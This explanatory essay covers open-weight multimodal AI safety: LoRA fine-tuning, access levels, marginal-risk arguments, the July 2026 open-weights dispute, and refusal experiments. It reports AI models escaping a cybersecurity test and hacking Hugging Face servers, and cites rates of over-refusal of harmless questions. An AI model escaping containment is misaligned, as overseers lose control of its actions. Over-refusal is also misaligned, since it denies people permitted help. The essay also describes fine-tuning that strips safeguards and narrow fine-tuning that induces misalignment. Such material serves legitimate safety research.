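# The safety of open multimodal AI models that anyone can query and fine-tune

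## What open multimodal models are and what the public can do with them

An open multimodal AI model works with more than one kind of data, such as text, images, sound or video, and anyone can download, run and retrain it. A model's weights are the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight. People often call such models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most of these releases leave out the training data and the code that produced the weights. Concordia AI, a social enterprise for AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, produced the framework together.

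Open release can make a model safer or more dangerous. Outside researchers can look for bad behaviour that the developer missed and retrain the model to correct it. Other people can use the same access to remove the model's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The size of both effects depends a good deal on how the models work and who has the hardware to run them.

### How a model turns a picture into an answer

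A vision-language model takes in images and text and answers in text. One example is Gemma 3 4B, which Google DeepMind released in March 2025. It has about 4.3 billion parameters (also called weights), which is small by current standards, but safety researchers still experiment on it.

This explanation starts with text because images have to fit into machinery built for it. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of processing blocks. In Gemma 3 4B, each vector has 2,560 numbers and the stack has 34 blocks. The last block's output is used to produce a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the stack again. This part of the model is called the decoder.

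*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how the model processes a picture. Software first resizes the picture to 896 by 896 pixels. An image encoder called SigLIP, with about 417 million parameters, then divides it into a 64 by 64 grid of squares, each 14 by 14 pixels, and computes a vector for each of the 4,096 squares. The model averages these vectors over blocks of four by four neighbours, which leaves a 16 by 16 grid of 256 vectors. A linear projection (one matrix multiplication) turns each of these into a list of 2,560 numbers, the length that the decoder expects. *PaliGemma* (2024), on an earlier Google model, explains that this last step is needed because image vectors and word vectors must have the same length before the model can join them end to end. The 256 projected vectors, called image tokens, go into the prompt beside the user's words,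 and the decoder processes them all as one sequence.

SigLIP's vectors represent what a picture shows before they reach the decoder. Google trained the encoder on captioned pictures to match each picture's vector to that of its own caption. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the team then kept the encoder frozen while training the language model, so the decoder had to learn to use the vectors the encoder already produced.

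Every image gets 256 tokens, whether it shows a blank wall or a page of small print. Google DeepMind reports that resizing can make text unreadable and small objects disappear. To address this, it cuts such images into crops and encodes each one separately, which raised the 4B model's score on a test of questions about infographics from 44.1 to 57.0.

An image token need not correspond to any word. A developer who has trained a model to refuse dangerous written requests therefore has to check whether it also refuses the same requests when a user sends them as images.

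Sound also usually enters through its own encoder. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) describes two open-weight examples. Google's Gemma 3n has an audio encoder with 0.68 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Omni uses a modified version of the speech recogniser Whisper. Some newer models have no separate encoders. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), recordings for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model are cut into 40-millisecond pieces. At 16,000 samples a second, each piece is a list of 640 numbers, which a projection maps straight into the decoder's space. Image patches are handled similarly. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) names this model and Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, as the first large open-weight models to take text, sound and images without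 separate encoders. Outsiders who want to change how such a model handles pictures have no separate encoder to modify.

An image generator turns words into a picture. Most open ones are diffusion models. In training, the developer adds random noise to pictures and the network learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of many steps, while vectors computed from the user's prompt steer the result. Video generators do this for many frames together. Because these generators produce images rather than text, they do not normally refuse requests in words. Safeguards instead consist of leaving certain pictures out of the training data and checking the prompt or the finished image.

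### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The software gives the model an input, compares its prediction with the desired output, adjusts the weights slightly to bring the two closer, and repeats. Full fine-tuning can adjust every weight, which takes far more memory than running the model because the software must also store extra values for each weight to calculate its adjustment.

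*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, a method that takes fewer computing resources. Much of a language model consists of matrices, large tables of numbers that multiply the vectors passing through the model. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA leaves W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer turns an input vector x into Wx + BAx instead of Wx. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The user picks r, called the rank. Training changes only B and A, which together contain r × (d + k) numbers.

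For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, which is 1/256 as many. B starts as all zeros, so the model's behavior is unchanged until training begins. The method relies on a guess that a new task needs only a simple change, even when the model is complex. Experiments by Hu and colleagues supported this guess. On GPT-3, a text-only model with 175 billion parameters, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough.

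On the same model, LoRA cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file that stores the result from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, which is small enough to email. The original weights still take up 350 gigabytes of memory during training, so LoRA helps much less when the model itself is too big for the user's machine. After training, the user can keep the add-on separate, to remove or swap later, or permanently add BA into W.

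Fine-tuning can also use small amounts of data. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) retrained Gemma 3 4B on 1,500 examples, using add-ons with ranks from 8 to 256 attached to both the vision and language parts of the model.

### Where refusals come from

After pre-training, its main stage of training, a model can continue text but does not reliably refuse unsafe requests. The developer then trains it to refuse them. For Gemma 3, Google DeepMind first filtered some unsafe material out of the pre-training data. After pre-training, it used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from sample answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which training rewards the answers that people prefer.

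Refusal is therefore a learned tendency, stored in the same weights as the model's grammar and its knowledge of chemistry. Further training can weaken it, even unintentionally. In some cases an outsider doesn't need to do any further training. According to its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* is available both with instruction training and with pre-training only.

A filter is a separate program, often a small model itself, that checks what goes into or comes out of the main model. Google's ShieldGemma 2, built on Gemma 3, labels images as dangerous, sexually explicit or violent. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) recommends placing a filter such as Meta's Llama Guard around Inkling and advises against relying on the model's refusals alone. This is sound advice for a company that runs a chatbot, since its customers cannot reach the filter, but it does nothing about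 a person who runs the model at home. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call external filters trivial to disable for anyone who holds the model. A hosted service can also add invisible marks to its pictures to show that a machine made them, but Tse and colleagues note that someone who runs an open-weight generator can simply leave the marks out.

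### Four levels of access

Most people use multimodal models through a hosted service. The model runs on the provider's computers, and users send it text and pictures through a web page or an API, which lets other programs connect to the model. Users can change the prompt and a few settings, and they can see and save the answers and, with some services, the probabilities behind them. The provider controls everything else and can watch for abuse, close accounts and replace the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o. After an update in April 2025, outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version.

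That control can prevent researchers from repeating a safety study, because nobody else can run a model after the company retires it. *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, a newsletter article from June 2026, describes a similar problem for applications. When Anthropic retired two Claude models from its API, every application that depended on them had to move to another model or stop working.

Some providers also offer fine-tuning as a hosted service, as Thinking Machines Lab does for Inkling through a product called Tinker. The customer supplies examples or a training program, the provider's machines run the training, and the customer can compare the model's answers before and after. This lets customers change the model's behaviour as well as observe it. They keep their data and results, but whether they can take the trained add-on elsewhere depends on the service. The provider can still inspect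 the examples and turn a customer away, but this offers limited protection. Casper and colleagues cite a series of studies in which fine-tuning broke a model's safeguards, and several of those studies used hosted services.

A user who downloads the weights can run the model without a provider and observe its internals, including every vector at every layer as it processes a picture. Tse and colleagues point out that some research on alignment and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a network) needs this access and cannot be done through an API. The user can also change any weight, with LoRA or by direct editing, and keep the copy for good on a machine with no internet connection.

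Once a model is open, its developer can no longer tell who uses it or for what. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. Nor can the developer close the model again, whereas a company that keeps a model closed can still open it later.

The fullest access includes the training data and the code. With only the weights, a researcher can establish that a model behaves badly and often locate the behaviour inside the network, but can seldom tell which training examples caused it. With the data as well, a researcher can search for those examples, remove them, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour goes away, provided somebody pays for the computing. The Allen Institute for AI releases its OLMo language models this way, but few other developers do. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, looked at 16 notable open releases in September 2026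 and found none with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The public can therefore test and alter the best-known open models, but can rarely trace a fault to its origin.

### Misuse, accident and misalignment

"Safety" covers several different problems, and access to the weights bears on each in its own way.

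Misuse is harm that a person intends. For example, someone might retrain an image generator to make sexual pictures of a classmate, in which case the model does what its user wants. An accident is unintended harm caused by an ordinary failure. If a user photographs a medicine box, Gemma 3 might shrink the image until the small print is illegible and then give the wrong dose. Misalignment is behaviour or an aim in the model itself that conflicts with what its developers or users intend.

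Gulati and Raval's experiment shows how misalignment differs from misuse. They trained Gemma 3 4B on racist answers to questions about faces, then asked it about everyday photographs unrelated to the training set. It gave harmful answers to those questions too. If an attacker had done the training, that would count as misuse. But a later user who asks an innocent question about a street scene gets a harmful answer without misusing the model.

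These categories are not always clearly separate. Tse and colleagues count it as an accident when harmless fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards, though to the user the result may look much like misalignment. They also leave loss of control, in which people can no longer restrain an AI system, off their list of open-weight risks because, as of November 2026, there was no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. They say they will add the category if the evidence changes.

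The distinction between misalignment and misuse matters most when a corrected model is released. Users of a misaligned model have good reason to install the new version, but people who want to misuse the model will keep the old one.

### What people can download, and what they can run

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling on 15 July 2026, after running its own safety tests. The model takes in text, images and audio and answers in text. It has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion of them for each token. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone run, alter and sell it. At full precision each parameter takes two bytes, so the weights alone take up about 1.95 terabytes. The model card therefore specifies at least 2 terabytes of memory on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run such models, which means eight Nvidia B300s or sixteen H200s. A compressed version, which stores each number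 less exactly, still needs 600 gigabytes.

Anyone is allowed to run Inkling, but very few people have the means to do so. Renting makes it more accessible. *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026), published by Hugging Face, which hosts the downloads, describes a smaller sibling called Inkling-Small, with 276 billion parameters. Its compressed version fits on a single B300, and Hugging Face rents out a ready-made installation for 22 dollars an hour. Either a university group or a criminal group could afford that for an experiment.

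The largest Chinese models pose the same difficulty. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 accept images, and Thinking Machines Lab reports vision scores for both. Their successor, Kimi K3, came out in July 2026 with a weights file of about 1.56 terabytes. Mozilla suggests running it on 64 or more processors and, according to Tom's Hardware, concluded that the model is open but most people who have it cannot run it.

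Alibaba publishes a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under the Apache licence but attaches commercial limits to the 2.4-trillion-parameter version, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report from October 2026 on work by the analyst firm RedMonk. Alibaba also released the weights of its multimodal model Qwen 2.5 Omni, but VentureBeat counted the later Qwen 3.5 Omni among the releases where the company was pulling back from full openness.

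Google's Gemma 4, first released in April 2026, is the model family that an ordinary computer owner can use. All its sizes accept images, and three accept sound. The 31-billion-parameter model needs 64 gigabytes for its weights, or about 19 after compression, while the smallest needs less than one gigabyte for text alone. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) presented the encoder-free version in June as a model for laptops. *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response* (Razzaq, 2026) reported in December that Google itself had built a version that predicts how cells respond to drugs.

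Open image and video generators tend to be smaller than the big language models. Stability AI's Stable Diffusion has been available for download since 2022, and Alibaba released the weights of its video generator Wan 2.1 in February 2025. Both have versions that run on one consumer graphics card, so people who are allowed to use these models can mostly run them too.

### How far open models trail closed ones

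The lag between open and closed models sets how long developers and governments have to prepare before a new ability is openly available. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese news summary from December 2026, reports the newest estimate of this lag, two to six months, by Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models. For each open-weight model, Raschka counts how many days earlier a closed model with at least the same score became available. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the top open model on 3 December 2026, matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days before it.

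This method measures each open model when it compares best with closed models. By 3 December, Anthropic had already released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368 on the same index, compared with 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag has not shrunk steadily either. Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, trailed by 71 days, and Kimi K3, from two years later, trailed by 95.

Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI, a research institute that merges many benchmarks into one index, put the average lag at four months for January to May 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in hacking skills, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the lag in hacking at six to seven months. The page also gives one of the few figures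 for images, a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly. That test has only 60 photographs of three pieces of furniture, so it is weak evidence about vision in general.

Public tests may overstate the abilities of open models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months when the test questions were public and by eight to ten months when they were private. Developers may have tuned their models to the public tests, or the questions may have been included in the training data.

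All these estimates concern the best open model, usually on rented or hosted machines. The gap is larger for people who want to run a model themselves, but its size depends on the measure. On Arena, where people compare two answers without knowing which model wrote them, Gemma 4 31B scored 1451 in June 2026, close to the 1475 scored by the best open model, which has 744 billion parameters. However, these scores reflect only which answers people prefer in a text chat. On the broader index in Mozilla's report, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one GPU scored 23 points below.

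## Arguments about who gains from open release

Much of the case for open release comes from computer security, where people have argued for decades about whether to publish source code. Supporters of publishing usually claim that many outsiders find more faults than a small team does, and that fixing those faults makes everyone safer. Both claims rest on assumptions that may not hold for an AI model.

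### Many examiners

Suppose n people examine a model independently, and each has a chance p of finding a particular fault. The chance that they all miss it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one person finds it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p = 0.02, 5 examiners have about a 10% chance of finding the fault and 200 have about a 98% chance.

The formula treats all examiners and all faults as alike. Nielsen and Landauer (1993) found in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* that a closely related model fitted 11 studies of people looking for flaws in user interfaces. But according to *Why and when five test users aren’t enough*, the approach can fail badly on a realistic website. It works for a simple count of problems but can mislead about how common or serious they are.

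Suppose, for example, that half of a model's faults have p = 0.04 and the other half have p = 0. The average is still 0.02, so the formula predicts that 200 people will find 98% of the faults, but they will find only half. A vision-language model could easily have faults with p = 0. If everyone tests it with typed questions, nobody will find a fault that appears only when the question is in an image.

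Examiners also tend to miss the same things. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson found that programs people write separately often do not fail independently. *Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) summarises the result as different people sometimes making the same mistake. People who test AI models may have even more mistakes in common, since many of them download the same benchmarks and attack tools. If 200 people run only ten distinct sets of tests, n is closer to 10, and the chance of finding the fault falls from 98% to 18%.

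*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), an early and detailed argument for caution, describes a contest in which OpenAI offered prizes for reports of unsafe behaviour in ChatGPT, which then handled only text. OpenAI received more than 1,500 submissions, but few described anything its own testers had missed. However, the entrants could only type prompts, and some faults appear only after fine-tuning. Outsiders can find those only if they have access to the weights.

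Many people can examine a closed model too. Ross Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* considers a company whose staff test a program with the source code before tens of thousands of outsiders test it without the code. Even if each outsider is a hundred times less effective, their combined effort soon exceeds that of the staff. By the same reasoning, a hosted chatbot with millions of users may get more scrutiny than an open model with a few thousand, at least for faults that show up in ordinary use.

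The same formula applies to attackers. If 50 attackers each have the same 2% chance of finding the fault, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will. If 200 well-meaning examiners are searching at the same pace, one of them will find it first in four cases out of five. Adding examiners therefore helps only if openness doesn't attract attackers in the same proportion.

Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, proved that making source code open helps attackers and defenders equally. After t hours of testing, with programmers fixing each bug they find, further failures appear at a rate of about K/t, where K depends on the initial quality of the code. If hiding the source code makes every bug λ times harder to find, the attacker's success rate is divided by λ. But the defenders' t hours of testing now achieve only what t/λ hours did before, so more bugs remain. This raises the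 failure rate to λK/t, and dividing by λ gives the attacker a rate of K/t, the same as with open code.

Anderson's proof assumes that bugs are numerous and independent, that people find them at random and that someone fixes each one immediately. When those conditions fail, one side gains, so Anderson did not conclude that openness makes no difference in practice. For example, in a system with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average, an attacker who needs only one bug will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, which gives roughly one chance in a thousand of having fixed the one the attacker uses. Nobody knows whether the faults of a large AI model are like this, but a model that accepts any picture or sentence has an enormous number of possible inputs.

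After a developer releases a model, other people fine-tune it and publish their own versions, any of which may have new faults. If nobody examines a version, those faults may go unnoticed. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) accept in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that published weights make outside scrutiny possible but do not guarantee it.

### Getting the repair to users

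A company that hosts a model can replace it for every user at once, while the developer of an open model can only publish a corrected version, which people may not install.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model with a million users misreads doses on photographs of medicine boxes. If the model is closed, the company finds and corrects the fault after 60 days, so users spend 60 million user-days with the faulty model. If the model is open, outsiders find the fault and publish a fix after 20 days, which 40% of users install at once and the rest never install. After a year, users have spent 20 million user-days with the fault before the fix and 207 million after it, or 227 million in all.

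Finding the fault 40 days sooner didn't make up for the users who never installed the fix. With these numbers, the open model would do better if more than about 88% of users installed the fix, or if the closed model's owner took longer than 227 days to fix the fault or never fixed it.

Owners are sometimes slow to fix flaws. Anderson cites a finding that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. Anderson's team once gave a vendor advance notice of a flaw, and the company spent the whole notice period arguing about which department was to blame. With an open model, outsiders can make the repair themselves instead of waiting. A host can also send a bad update to every user as quickly as a good one, as happened with GPT-4o in April 2025.

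Many people use open models through hosting companies, which weakens the contrast. Kapoor and colleagues note that developers may be able to work with these companies on monitoring. A host that installs a corrected version protects all its customers, but people running private copies remain exposed.

Software users usually want security patches because the patches protect them, but *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* points out that users of an AI model may have a reason to refuse one. A safety update often removes a capability, and someone who uses an image generator to make nude art will want to keep the old version. Users with no reason to refuse a patch often don't know it exists, or find that the new version doesn't work with their other software.

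The same paper draws on work by Shevlane and Dafoe about when publishing a technology helps defenders more than attackers. This depends on whether each side could have obtained the knowledge anyway, how well each can use it, how many more people will work on defences, whether good fixes exist, and how hard they are to distribute. These factors favour defenders in the case of ordinary software, because attackers can often find the bugs without help, and a patch usually removes a bug completely and installs itself. They favour defenders less in the case of AI models, because researchers often can't locate the cause of a fault, and further training may only make it less frequent. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would tend to favour attackers as models became more capable. That conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on repairs being poor and slow to spread, so better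 repair methods could change it.

### Waiting before release

Because nobody can undo an open release, it can pay to wait even if opening the model now looks good on average.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has a 90% chance of being harmless, in which case opening it brings society 10 units of benefit. There is a 10% chance that it has a dangerous ability, in which case opening it does 50 units of harm. Opening it now has an average net benefit of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. Suppose also that six months of testing would reveal which case is true, but the delay would reduce the benefit from 10 to 8. The developer would then open the model only if it was harmless, for an average benefit of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. Waiting is better, even though opening the model immediately also has a positive average benefit.

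Delaying release works only if the developer learns something in the meantime. If the developer learns nothing in the six months and opens the model anyway, the average falls to 2.2. Anyone calling for a delay should therefore explain what the developer will find out and how.

Before publishing a model's weights, the developer can offer the model through a monitored service, watch how people misuse it and add safeguards. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* argues that if the developer keeps having to add safeguards, that is evidence against publishing the weights, because users could then remove those safeguards.

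Delay also has drawbacks. Researchers have to wait for weights they need, competitors may take the developer's customers, and people who would have benefited go without. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* opposes holding open models back as a general precaution, though it accepts that it may be impossible to withdraw a model if its dangers are discovered after release.

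A company that delays deciding whether to release a model also has to protect the weights, because a leak would take away that choice. Meta gave the weights of its text-only LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week anyone could get them on the internet.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. Publishing a dangerous model may add little risk if it gives the same instructions as a library book. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing marginal risk and applied them to sexual images of people who have not consented, a harm that directly involves open image generators.

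1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here, individuals and groups on platforms such as Telegram make sexual pictures of public figures or people they know.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models. People had long used Photoshop for this, and a Telegram bot built on older techniques had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. Establish what defences already exist. Social media companies can remove the pictures, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across platforms.
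4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Users can fine-tune an open generator to depict a particular person, after which people with no expertise can use it. Several real incidents had already harmed people.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Many generators run on a laptop or phone, so nobody can realistically stop them from spreading. Platforms can, however, act against versions that people have tailored for this purpose.
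6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. Even if future generators have robust safeguards, people will continue to misuse the old ones.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk here, but not in automated searches for software vulnerabilities. Attackers already had tools for these searches, defenders could use the same models on systems they knew better, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models.

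That second conclusion is much less convincing now. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its most advanced models had escaped from a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face servers, according to The Indian Express. Those models were closed, but open models are only a few months behind closed ones in hacking ability. Anyone applying the six steps today would need new evidence for the fourth and fifth.

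The framework was useful in 2024 because it showed how little earlier studies had established. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of different kinds of misuse against it and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps. They acknowledged that the framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. It also covers only deliberate misuse, so it is little help in assessing a misaligned model that harms a user who asked an innocent question.

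The main objection is that comparing each release with the models already available lets small increases in risk add up. Suppose a rule permits any release that adds no more than half a percentage point to the yearly chance of some disaster. After twenty releases, the chance could have risen by ten points even though every release passed. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes judging each open-weight release against the one before as a slippery slope.

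Developers do reason this way. Before releasing gpt-oss, a text-only open-weight model, OpenAI trained it to perform malicious tasks and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that this compares the model with a baseline that changes over time. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to competitors' models in a similar way. Microsoft's framework mentions existing open-weight models. One company's open release can therefore give another a reason to weaken the safeguards on a closed model.

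The usual defence of releasing a second dangerous model is that it adds no risk if the first is already available. Williams and colleagues show that this holds only if a person planning an attack knows about the first model, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing from using both together. The defence is weaker still for accidents, because a second model that gives bad medical advice reaches more patients.

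A commenter on the forum post *Marginal risk is BS* uses an example about superintelligent AI to show how far marginal risk can differ from total risk. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building a system capable of killing everyone, and the first to succeed has only a 10% chance of having made it safe. Together they create an 89% chance of disaster. If one of them stopped, the chance would fall only to 86%, so each developer could truthfully report that it adds about three percentage points of risk.

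This doesn't refute the six steps, because Kapoor and colleagues allow for baselines other than the present. An assessor could instead compare each release with the technology of 2023. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least state which kind of baseline they use. But a fixed baseline also has a drawback. If an equally dangerous model is already on thousands of computers, blocking a new one may bring little safety while denying people its benefits. Reporting both figures makes sense, because the comparison with existing models helps to judge a single release and the one with 2023 shows how far the total risk has risen.

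### The dispute of July 2026

These arguments became a public dispute after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Its performance alarmed American companies, and some US officials were reportedly considering banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July 2026, a group of 25 companies and organisations published an open letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). By 3 August, Microsoft's copy of the letter (*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026) listed more than 270 signatories. OpenAI, Google and Amazon had joined, but Anthropic had not.

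The letter argues that open weights let many teams find and fix vulnerabilities, that defenders need models as capable as those their attackers use, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. It also concedes that developers lose control of released weights and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. It supports the safety claim mainly by citing the history of open-source software, a comparison that Shevlane and Dafoe had already questioned.

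Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a company post on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, along with tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against companies that train models on a competitor's outputs on an industrial scale.

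The disagreement is about whether openness makes safeguards easier to develop and helps defenders more than attackers, not about whether to ban open models. Amodei doubts that it necessarily does either, and thinks the opposite at least as likely. The main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, whereas developing and distributing a defence would take years.

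That asymmetry is plausible, but Amodei offers it as a worry, not a finding. It also holds only if a model could supply what attackers now lack. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from 2024 in which language models did not give people significantly better access than the internet to the information needed for a biological attack. They added that information may not be the main obstacle. Models have improved so much since then that neither study can settle the question now.

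The letter's argument is strongest in cybersecurity. When Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's models, it first tried a commercial model, but the safeguards blocked the work, so it used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from China. The defender needed an open model in this case, but the commercial provider could also have solved the problem by giving verified defenders a less restricted version. The case is therefore better evidence against crude safeguards than for publishing weights.

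Companies on both sides stand to gain commercially from their positions. Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models, and Shepard (2026) notes that wider use of open models could raise those sales. Hugging Face hosts open models and rents out machines to run them. Anthropic sells access to closed models and was heading for a stock market listing that could value it at a trillion dollars, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of using fear of AI to obtain rules that only it could easily meet.

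Commercial interest doesn't explain everyone's position, though. *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026), published the day the letter appeared, named OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as the companies with the most to gain from a crackdown, but OpenAI and Google signed the letter within days. Even when a company does profit from a claim, the claim may still be correct.

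Each part of the disagreement needs different evidence. The claim about finding and fixing faults depends on how many faults outsiders found that they could not have found through a hosted service, and how many running copies then received the fix. The claim about safeguards depends on whether protections that researchers develop on open models still work after someone with the weights tries to remove them. Answering the question about defenders would require trials that give people realistic attack and defence tasks, with an open model, a safeguarded closed model or only the internet. Researchers would have to run these trials separately for biology and cybersecurity, because the answer may differ.

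Amodei wants to answer such questions by testing models before release. Testing can measure what a model can do, but not how many users will install a later fix. The letter calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which would avoid restrictions based on speculation. But for an open model, evidence of harm may come only after it is too late to withdraw the weights. Neither document mentions sexual images made without consent, although Kapoor and colleagues had already found in 2024 that open models were causing demonstrated harm through such images.

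## Experiments on how images and sound change a model's safety

Outsiders can learn a good deal about a finished model's safety by sending it requests and counting how often it gives harmful answers to dangerous ones and how often it refuses harmless ones. Adding a picture or a voice can change both counts, even when the words of the request stay the same.

### Teaching a language model to see

Developers often build a vision-language model from a language model that already refuses dangerous written requests. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested how this step affects refusals. They took LLaMA-2 Chat 7B, a text-only model that Meta had trained to refuse such requests, and trained it further on captioned pictures and conversations about pictures from the public LLaVA project. Harmful training examples could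 weaken refusals by themselves, so the team first removed every example that a text classifier or an image detector flagged as unsafe.

The team then gave the model dangerous text-only requests. It gave harmful answers to 10.4% of them before the visual training and 54.4% afterwards. On three sets of requests that included pictures, the trained model gave harmful answers 96.2% of the time. This figure has no baseline because the original model could not take pictures. After the same visual training, Tulu-2 7B, a model with the same architecture, gave harmful answers to 64.7% of the text requests and 95.4% of those with pictures.

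The visual training also removed some unnecessary refusals. The original LLaMA-2 Chat refused 68% of a set of harmless questions with alarming wording, such as how to "kill" a computer process, and the training cut this to 19.6%. The model's general usefulness on text tasks hardly changed, so the training had made it more willing to answer all requests, including dangerous ones, rather than simply damaging it.

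To explain this, Lee and colleagues looked at layers 6 to 14 (of 32), which earlier research had linked to recognising and refusing malicious requests. They compared the vectors in each layer before and after the visual training, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity fell to about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14 and to about 0.2 in the deeper layers, so they could not tell from the size of the change which layers mattered.

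In a second, more informative experiment, the team repeated the visual training with layers 6 to 14 frozen, and the model kept more of its refusals. Freezing the deeper layers did not have the same benefit, even though those layers had changed more. But freezing layers 6 to 14 lowered the average rate of harmful answers across the text and picture tests only from 75.3% to 66.4%, and most of the gain was on text. The altered layers therefore explain only part of the loss of safety. Another part is probably that LLaMA-2 Chat had learned to refuse written requests but not pictures.

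LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and many developers now include pictures in their safety training, which also greatly reduced harmful answers in this study. The 96.2% figure is therefore a poor guide to a model like Gemma 4, but it is more relevant when someone downloads a text model and adds vision without further safety training.

### What a blank picture does

A blank image can change a model's answers. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) sent models the same requests with and without a blank white image. They used the same image file each time, so it contained no information about any particular request. The team tested four hosted models and seven open-weight ones, and added no filters of its own.

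The clearest effect was on harmless questions about sensitive subjects, such as privacy, self-harm or violence. The table gives the results for eight of the models, each asked 100 questions.

| Model | Access | Refused as text only | Change with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | hosted | 12% | +51 points |
| GPT-4o mini | hosted | 12% | +34 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | hosted | 11% | +23 points |
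| Gemini 2.5 Flash | hosted | 16% | −3 points |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | open-weight | 51–54% | +28 to +32 points, in three runs |
| InternVL3 8B | open-weight | 48% | +7 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | open-weight | 38% | −1 point |
| Pixtral 12B | open-weight | 4% | −2 points |

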